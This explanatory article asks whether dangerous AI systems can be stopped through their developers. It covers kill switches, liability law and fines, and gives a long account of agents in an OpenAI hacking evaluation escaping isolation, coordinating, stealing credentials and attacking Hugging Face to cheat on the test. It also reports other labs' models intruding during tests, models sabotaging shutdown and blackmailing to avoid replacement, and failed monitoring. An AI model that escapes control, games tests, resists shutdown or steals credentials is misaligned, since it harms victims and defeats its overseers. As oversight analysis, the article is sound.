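# Can a dangerous AI system be stopped by controlling its developer?

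## What has to be stopped, and who holds the parts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that carries out tasks such as writing, programming or booking travel, using a model that has learned from large amounts of data. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the best-known systems. When a system causes harm or acts in ways nobody intended, a common proposal is to make its developer, the company or group that trained the model, stop it. How well this can work depends on which parts the system needs to run and who holds them, because the developer often holds only some of them.

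### The parts of a running system

The central part is the model, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, known as weights, whenever the network makes a mistake on its examples. The result is a very large file of numbers. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits on an ordinary hard drive. It holds about 2.78 trillion numbers and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD (2026).

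The file does nothing until a computer runs it. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and the largest models need servers with specialised chips to do this, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers then build other software around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, so it can work through a task over many steps with little supervision.

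An agent also needs permission to act. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that a model by itself only produces output. If a user asks for an email to be sent, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program that holds the password or digital key to the account sends the email. Such passwords and keys are the agent's credentials. Whoever controls them can cut the agent off by closing the account or revoking the key, whatever the model produces.

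### Who holds each part

An AI agent that pays a firm's suppliers can depend on several companies. One company trains the model, and a cloud company may run it on rented servers. A software maker writes the program that reads the invoices and calls the model, and the firm itself supplies the login to its bank. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds that nobody controls a chain like this from one end to the other. Developers also know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the users who do know may never hear about the weaknesses.

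Many companies that sell agents build them on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different parties control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something untouched.

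| Where the halt applies | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The program's access to tools and accounts | Customer | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Customer or cloud company | The model, and the option of starting the program elsewhere |
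| The servers running the model | Developer | The agent's program, with its requests to tools already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying and not running |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Anything the agent has already done to outside systems |

In the supplier example, the firm can revoke the bank login without asking anyone. This protects the firm's money but doesn't stop the same model from working for other customers. The developer can stop the model from answering everybody, but payment orders that the program has already sent may still go through, and stopping the model doesn't bring back money that has left the account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that switching off a model works well when it runs on known machines, but less well once other people and systems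 have acted on its output.

The developer may also control fewer of the parts in the table when a cloud company runs its model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates and that the developers cannot access. In its guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic also tells customers that its staff cannot reach the machines that run Claude there. Stopping those machines requires Amazon's cooperation as well as Anthropic's.

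### Suspending, shutting down and preventing a restart

People who call for a "kill switch" may want different results. Suspending a model means cutting users off from it while keeping its weights. Shutting it down means stopping every running copy, including copies the developer uses for its own work. Preventing a restart means making sure no one can run the model again. In practice, a kill switch is any maintained technical means of quickly suspending a model or shutting it down, and it is rarely a single device.

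The events of June 2026 show the difference between suspending an AI system, shutting it down and preventing its restart. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was about as thorough as a suspension can be. Yet by July 1, as Perez recounts, Fable 5 was back in service worldwide, with a new filter against the weakness that had worried the government. Anthropic could restore it because it still had the weights. A shutdown would have required stopping any copies still running inside the company or with its partners. To prevent a restart, Anthropic would have had to destroy the weights and make sure nobody else had them.

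Researchers have broken these degrees into finer steps. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to incidents, begins with mild measures such as blocking individual users or limiting how many requests they can send. Its severe measures include removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its associated data, and forbidding redeployment until an independent review approves it. The plan covers only models to which the developer still controls access. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out a similar series of steps for companies that host models, starting with rate limits, then suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model, and finally closing the whole platform.

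Most of these steps are reversible, and the person ordering the stop often wants them to be. A hospital or a power company may depend on the model, and the alarm may turn out to be false. Investigators may also need the weights as evidence. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights when the government orders a stop. A developer could comply fully with such an order and still be able to restart the model the next day.

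Permanent removal is much harder, argues Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *The Closing Window* (2026). Weights can be copied as easily as any other file, and training produces many copies because developers run the model on many chips and save intermediate versions. A thief might have taken a copy before anyone checked, and the developer could secretly keep one too. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to verify that a model has been deleted. Even if a developer deletes every copy it has, a government or rival state has no reliable way to confirm it.

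### Why running a model takes so much less hardware than training it

A surviving copy matters only if its holder has the computers to run it, and running a model takes far fewer than training one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it.

Training a model takes far more chips than running it because training involves far more computation. During the main stage of training, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples and keep adjusting the weights. To finish within weeks or months, they spread the job across many chips working in parallel. Bengio and colleagues put the number at tens or hundreds of thousands, in line with Barnett's range. To answer a question, the operator only has to load one copy of the finished weights into the chips' memory,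 leave some room for the calculation, and run it.

Kimi K3 is an example. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* page dates the model to July 16, 2026, with the weights available for anyone to download by July 27. On July 27, AMD published instructions for running it on one machine with eight GPUs. AMD estimates that the weights plus the working memory for one very long text fill about 71 percent of each chip's memory, before other overhead. Barnett's lower figure for training is 1,250 times as many chips as the eight in that machine.

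AMD's engineers tested whether the model would load and answer 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly, and they made no claims about speed. A public service needs far more than one such machine. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Closing the large data centres would cut most of them off, but it would not stop a small group with a copy of the weights and a single suitable server.

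Barnett considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one that already exists, because training requires a site with tens of thousands of chips, which is hard to hide, while a trained model can run on an easily hidden machine with eight. Barnett adds that the gap is this large because of how developers build models today, and that later methods might narrow it.

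### Three kinds of danger

Whether a stop is adequate also depends on where the danger comes from. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, in which people use a model to cause harm, from malfunctions, in which the system itself fails or escapes its operators' control. Someone planning a stop also has to allow for the possibility that the developer intends the harm.

When people misuse a model, the developer may not need to stop it. It can block the offending accounts, filter certain requests or slow down heavy users without cutting off everyone else. The public version of Fable 5 had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. When someone demonstrated a way around them, the suspension gave Anthropic time to train a better filter. These measures all depend on requests passing through a service that the developer or a cooperative partner controls,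 so they offer little protection against someone who has the weights and a server to run them on.

A model that acts against its developer's intentions requires a broader response. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 700 of the company's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. Because there is no abusive customer to block in such a case, somebody has to halt the model and the programs acting for it, and revoke any credentials the agents have obtained. Telling the model to stop may not be enough. Perez cites experiments in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. The experimenters had built those situations to provoke resistance, and on a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios the rate was roughly 16 percent. Even the lower rate is a good reason to put the means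 of stopping an agent outside its reach, as Perez recommends.

In both situations the developer normally has its own reasons to want the problem fixed, but that changes if the developer is causing the harm deliberately. Perez gives the example of Volkswagen, whose managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Prosecutors and courts had to hold the company to account. A developer that deliberately used its model to attack others would not want to switch it off, and if forced to suspend it could restart it from a hidden copy. The model would have to be stopped by people who hold other parts of the system, such as the cloud company, the data centre or the customers whose accounts it uses, or by a state able to seize the machines.

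## Why the developer seems the obvious place to act

When a car turns out to have faulty brakes, people look first to the company that built it, because it has the designs, the sales records and the money for repairs. People who want an AI developer to stop its own system reason similarly, and their case is strong for most systems in use today.

Developers are few and easy to find. Most commercial agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so someone who traces a problem to the model has a short list of companies to contact. The developer also knows the model better than its customers do, because it trained the model and tested it before release. If the model runs on servers controlled by the developer, or by a cloud partner that follows its instructions, the developer can end access without going to each customer. The developer earns money from the model, so it seems fair to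 make it pay for the damage. It is also a company with assets and directors, so a court can fine it or order it to change its practices. A court can't do either to a model, and pursuing the hundreds of millions of people who use one would be impractical.

The claim about knowledge needs qualifying, because developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk tried rewording the standing instructions that Grok receives before each user's message, but complained that the problem was in the underlying model. Not knowing why a model misbehaves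 makes it hard to repair, but matters much less for switching it off, which only requires control of the servers.

### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legal scholars call the party in this position the least-cost avoider. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, a short introduction to the idea, credits it to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi argued that in some situations the party that can prevent or remedy a harm most cheaply should pay to prevent it.

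Suppose a flaw in a model makes agents reveal passwords, and 1,000 businesses use those agents. If each business spends $10,000 on a filter, together they spend $10 million. If the developer could retrain the model for $1 million, making the developer liable puts the cost on the party that can fix the flaw for a tenth of the price.

However, whether the developer can prevent a harm most cheaply depends on the harm. A firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers can ask its bank to cap each payment, which costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of the model. The firm can therefore avoid that loss more cheaply than the developer can. In many accidents, both should take some care. The developer's advantage is greatest for faults that every copy of a model shares.

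Calabresi and Hirschoff used this reasoning in a test for strict liability, the rule that someone who causes a harm pays for it however careful they were. They compared their test with the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the accidents it could be expected to prevent. Under their own test, a court would ask only which party was in the better position to compare those costs and act on the result. With a new frontier model, that party is usually the developer, because it can test the model before anyone else uses it.

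Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts with blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. If rubble from a blast hits a bystander, or the tiger bites a neighbour, the person responsible has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. People harmed by AI in the United States must instead prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

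The economic argument is that developers keep the profits from a frontier model while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality and usually propose charging whoever creates it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can measure each ton and estimate the harm it adds, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. The risk of a new AI model is very hard to price in advance, but investigators can often trace a particular harm to a system and the people who built it, so it makes more sense to charge developers after harm occurs.

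Weil also thinks strict liability would produce more safety research. Under a negligence rule, a developer that followed established precautions is not liable. Those precautions may not be enough, because no one yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm even if it followed them, so it has a reason to look for better ones.

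Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. They worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation, that the law of accidents changes too slowly, and that some developers would blunder ahead despite the risk of being sued. Weil replies that legislatures could settle the rules before any accident happens, and could require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither convince an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own would then be unable to deploy its model. Weil concedes that liability works poorly across borders and would start to fail if a government took over the AI companies.

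### Five conditions that must all hold

The legal argument is about who should pay to prevent harm. Stopping a system that is already causing it asks more of the developer, and five things have to be true at once:

1. People know which developer made the system.
2. The developer can reach every copy that matters.
3. Someone can make the developer act if it is unwilling.
4. The developer acts before the serious harm is done.
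5. Its action is enough to end the danger.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 met all five conditions, at least for the government's purposes. Nobody doubted whose models they were, Anthropic could cut off their users, and the government's order was binding. There was no attack in progress that had to be stopped in time, and removing access was enough because the government's concern was who could use the models.

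Even if each of the five conditions is likely to hold, it can be much less likely that all of them do. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds in 90 percent of cases and that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others failing. All five would then hold in about 59 percent of cases (0.9 to the fifth power), so going to the developer would fail in about two cases out of five.

Independence is doubtful, however, and the result depends heavily on it. The developer would succeed in 90 percent of cases if every condition failed in the same 10 percent, but in only 50 percent if no two conditions ever failed together, because each would then fail in a different 10 percent.

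The three conditions are likely to fail together. A company that keeps thorough records of what its agents do will recognise its own system sooner, find the copies faster and act earlier. A system that hides its activity makes all three harder. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI smarter than people would conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed anything, it might already have code running elsewhere on the internet or in a hostile state's data centre.

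The next table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how clustering changes the estimate. In five cases out of six, the system does not try to hide, and each condition is very likely to hold. In the sixth, the system hides, and each condition has a 50% chance of holding. Within each group, the conditions are independent.

| | System does not hide (5 in 6 cases) | System hides (1 in 6 cases) | All cases |
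|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each condition holds | 98% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that all five hold | 90% | 3% | 76% |

Each condition still holds 90 percent of the time overall, and the total success rate has risen from 59 to 76 percent. But nearly all the successes are in the easier cases. Someone who knew only the average would greatly overestimate the chance of stopping a system that was trying to escape, and underestimate the chance of stopping an ordinary hosted chatbot.

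### What penalties can change

The usual way to make an unwilling company act is to threaten it with a penalty. Penalties work mainly before any harm happens, and Weil stresses that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions, rather than the eventual award. A developer that expects to pay for accidents may test its models for longer, give its agents fewer permissions or spend more on monitoring. Once an agent has escaped its operators, a bigger fine changes very little, because the company normally wants the agent stopped already but lacks the information or access to stop it.

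The agent doesn't share its maker's fear of punishment either. The company pays the fine, which affects the model only if the company responds by training or restricting it differently. In a misaligned model, some of that training has already failed. Threatening the model itself could make matters worse. MIRI cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The situations were artificial, but the results don't support the hope that a model will behave well because it has something to lose.

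Penalties also stop adding deterrence once they exceed what the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible bill of $100,000 like a bill of $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

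The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected damage, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A company worth less than the loss can lose only its own assets, so it counts those instead of the full loss and spends too little on care.

A hypothetical AI company is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $1.5 billion safeguard would cut that chance to 1 percent, preventing $10 billion of expected damage. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $1 billion. That is less than the safeguard costs, so a company that cared only about money would leave it out.

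A negligence rule does better here if courts treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, because buying it then frees the company from liability. The company compares the safeguard's $1.5 billion cost with a 2 percent chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion, and buys the safeguard. Shavell found more generally that when assets are too small to cover the harm, negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. This is a problem for Weil, who argues for strict liability and worries mainly about catastrophe. But negligence loses this advantage if courts don't know which safeguard to require, and Weil's argument starts from the premise that they don't.

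In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a different answer to the problem of limited assets. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should charge for that risk earlier. They would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, whenever a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

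Weil imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would total $10 million. If a jury also found that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected damage from that risk would be $2 billion, and each victim would receive a further $20 million.

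The punitive part of this award is 200 times the compensation. Weil admits that American courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding any punitive damages. The method also relies on small accidents coming first. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, the company never faces these damages. A company might also get better at preventing small, visible failures while leaving the larger risk untouched. Weil acknowledges this and would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

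Compulsory insurance doesn't depend on a warning accident, because the developer starts paying for the risk as soon as it buys the policy. But according to Shavell's analysis, insurance leads to proper care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one risking its own assets. For AI, insurance will therefore probably encourage some precautions more than others. An insurer can ask a developer to demonstrate that it can shut a model down within an hour, but would struggle to check whether the model has goals the developer doesn't know about.

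Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can influence a director whose company has nothing left to lose. Neither prison nor fines will do much to deter a developer that intends the harm and has its government's protection.

The best reply to these objections is that incentives determine whether there is a way to stop the system when somebody needs one. A developer has to track where copies of the system are running, have staff on call who are allowed to cut them off, and rehearse the procedure. This costs money and brings in none, so a company under no pressure may put it off. In Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the lawyer Parag Amin compares a compulsory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must have. A penalty for not having an extinguisher can't put out a fire, but it makes businesses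 more likely to have one.

### What a fine of $20 million a day would do

Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The same fine would be a much heavier burden for a developer with revenue of $500 million a year than for one with $50 billion.

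| | Revenue of $50 billion a year | Revenue of $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $137 million | $1.4 million |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | About 15% of daily revenue | About 15 times daily revenue |
| Maximum fine for having no kill switch | About 1.5% of daily revenue | About 1.5 times daily revenue |

The smaller company could not hold out for long, because after 25 days its fines would equal a year's revenue. The larger one could pay the maximum fine every day of the year and still keep about 85 percent of its revenue, so it seems able to afford the fines.

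But a developer that obeys an order to stop a model loses only the revenue from that model. Suppose the larger company sells several models and the order covers one that brings in $10 million a day. Obeying would cost the company $10 million a day, compared with $20 million for refusing. Refusing would cost less only if the model brought in more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The real threshold is probably higher, because some customers would switch to the company's other models and the company could use the servers for other work.

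A company might lose more than a model's revenue. Customers may leave for a rival and never come back. An internal-only model, which the developer uses itself and has not released, may earn nothing directly but still be the one the company most wants to keep, because its research depends on it. The website If Anyone Builds It also expresses doubt that companies will give up income voluntarily, and claims that when developers caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. A fine larger than a model's sales could therefore still be too small to change the company's mind.

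The penalty for having no switch should be compared with the cost of a switch, and again not with the $50 billion in revenue. At $2 million a day, the penalty is $730 million a year. If a developer were certain to pay that, it would save money by building and maintaining a switch for anything less. The smaller of the two fines could therefore do more good than the larger, because it applies before anything has gone wrong and doesn't require the company to give up any sales. Both sums are maximums, however, and they would have less effect if the department rarely imposed them.

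### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already trying to hold a developer responsible under laws that were not written for AI. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community.

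Part of the argument is close to Calabresi's. Bonta writes that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But the complaint doesn't rest on strict liability, and most of its opening is about fault. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, left out safeguards while experimenting with them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. He also says the company has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

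OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users.

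Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, as well as to impose civil penalties and make it surrender its profits from the risky practices. The order could matter more than the money. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense and carry on, but if it disobeys a court order, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep adding sanctions until it complies.

The case also shows a drawback of relying on the developer, which knows the system best but also holds most of the evidence. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If Bonta is right, a regulator deciding whether it needs to stop a model could have the same trouble getting evidence, with much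 less time to resolve it.

Lawsuits move far too slowly to stop a running system. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and Bonta's office sued four months after it. The office had announced its investigation roughly two months before suing, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Even an instant court order would have been little use in July, because OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

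## Finding out whose system it is

A developer can only stop a system that it recognises as its own. Victims can see what an agent does to their computers, but usually not which model is behind it or who is running it. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This should have been an easy case, since OpenAI had trained the models, was running them on its own servers and had records of what they did.

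### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with many of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and each other to keep them harmless. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got past the isolation, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find solutions or clues about how the test was marked.

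The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's August technical report. The last column shows the number of days until July 20, when the company linked its agents to the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days until OpenAI made the link |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents | 69 |
| May 26 | Agents gain unintended access to the internet | 55 |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to the evaluation, but on-call staff let it continue | 23 |
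| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident; evaluations resume two days later | 15 |
| July 10 | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials and share them | 10 |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 9 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 3 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert | 1 |

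The first message was a harmless note that an agent in a training run left on an internal server, asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered.

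OpenAI had its clearest chance on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Because the run was a test of hacking ability, the scan may have looked like part of the task. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to experiments that OpenAI started on July 8. The company would have had to halt its cyber evaluations until it understood what the agents were doing.

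Late on July 4, the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and built a replacement. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the models. On July 8, the day after evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

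OpenAI let outside researchers study what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On July 10 one agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents broke into Hugging Face the next day. Within 13 hours of first running commands on one of its machines, they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

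Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, could describe the intruder only as an autonomous agent system. The company didn't know whether someone had bypassed a hosted model's restrictions or was running an open-weight model. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

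OpenAI found out whose system it was while dealing with a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into its own research systems. Its monitoring tool raised an alert just after noon UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

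On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intruder stole them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

### What each company could stop

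The nine days after the break-in are a better measure of the risk to outsiders than the 69 days. During those nine days, Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder whose developer could have switched it off but didn't know the system was its own. The 69 days make OpenAI look slower than it was, since few companies would halt their research because an agent asked for a file.

OpenAI, the developer, acknowledged in its first public account (2026) that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' security teams made contact. A victim controls its own machines and credentials, so it can shut an agent out without knowing who made it.

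It was also lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' test runs, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, had ended by the morning of July 12. They attribute the drop in activity against Hugging Face partly to this and partly to the agents' failure to find anything that would help them cheat. An attacker with no time limit and a better reason to stay would probably have been harder to remove.

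Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents from attacking anyone else, because they were running on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could, and it began ending the runs on July 19, before it knew they were connected to Hugging Face. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of internal-only models and locking away their weights. On July 25 it stopped training the model mainly responsible and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. So even with full control of the servers, OpenAI took ten days from the alert to account for every version it knew of.

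OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have caught the agents earlier. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the software might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. An alert is also not enough by itself. The staff on duty on June 27 had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, and OpenAI has since written rules on when responders should pause agents.

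### What other developers found in their records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23 and by the next day had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had left them with access. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

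In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen computers downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. PyPI didn't need to know who had made the package to remove it. But by then Claude had stolen credentials from one of the computers, which belonged to a security company, and used them to get further into the company's systems.

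The search missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Although Anthropic had all the records, it didn't notice the intrusion until August, seven months later, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

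The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* made Meta's case public, and Meta confirmed the report on August 5. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. It told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

Google took longer to say anything. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such incidents, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in tests also run by Irregular. Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only on September 18, after the newspaper asked. Google said they didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was a real company.

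Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, in which the agents broke through a barrier. This difference may help explain how the companies found out about the incidents. OpenAI's agents scanned a network, crashed a server and stole administrator rights, and each action set off an alarm or an investigation. A model that uses an open internet connection does nothing unusual until it attacks someone, so its developer may not notice without reading the transcripts.

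Outsiders have found more of OpenAI's agents. According to Willison, independent researchers reported in September that some agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, and that others had passed thousands of messages to each other through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents that appear to have begun on May 12. It announced this in October, nearly five months after that date.

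### When a stranger is running the agents

In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, the developer or its contractor ran the test and could look up what the model had done. An agent is harder to trace when somebody else is running it. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access deliberately switched on. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised actions online. One of them, running on Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, and a passer-by on the code-sharing site GitHub warned that it was malware. Someone who sees such a GitHub account has no obvious way to tell that Claude is behind it, or that a British government institute is running Claude. The institute found the activity in its own tests and published it, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

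Sometimes the company hosting the model notices the criminal first. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated, and uncovered an espionage campaign that relied mainly on AI to carry out its attacks. A developer can see which account the requests come from and close it without knowing the customer's real name, even if the victims have noticed nothing.

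The victim's investigators start from the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The software changed its own internet addresses without an operator. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign to a suspected criminal motivated by money. That gives a likely motive but doesn't identify which account to close. An investigation that took nine days would also finish long after a six-hour attack had ended.

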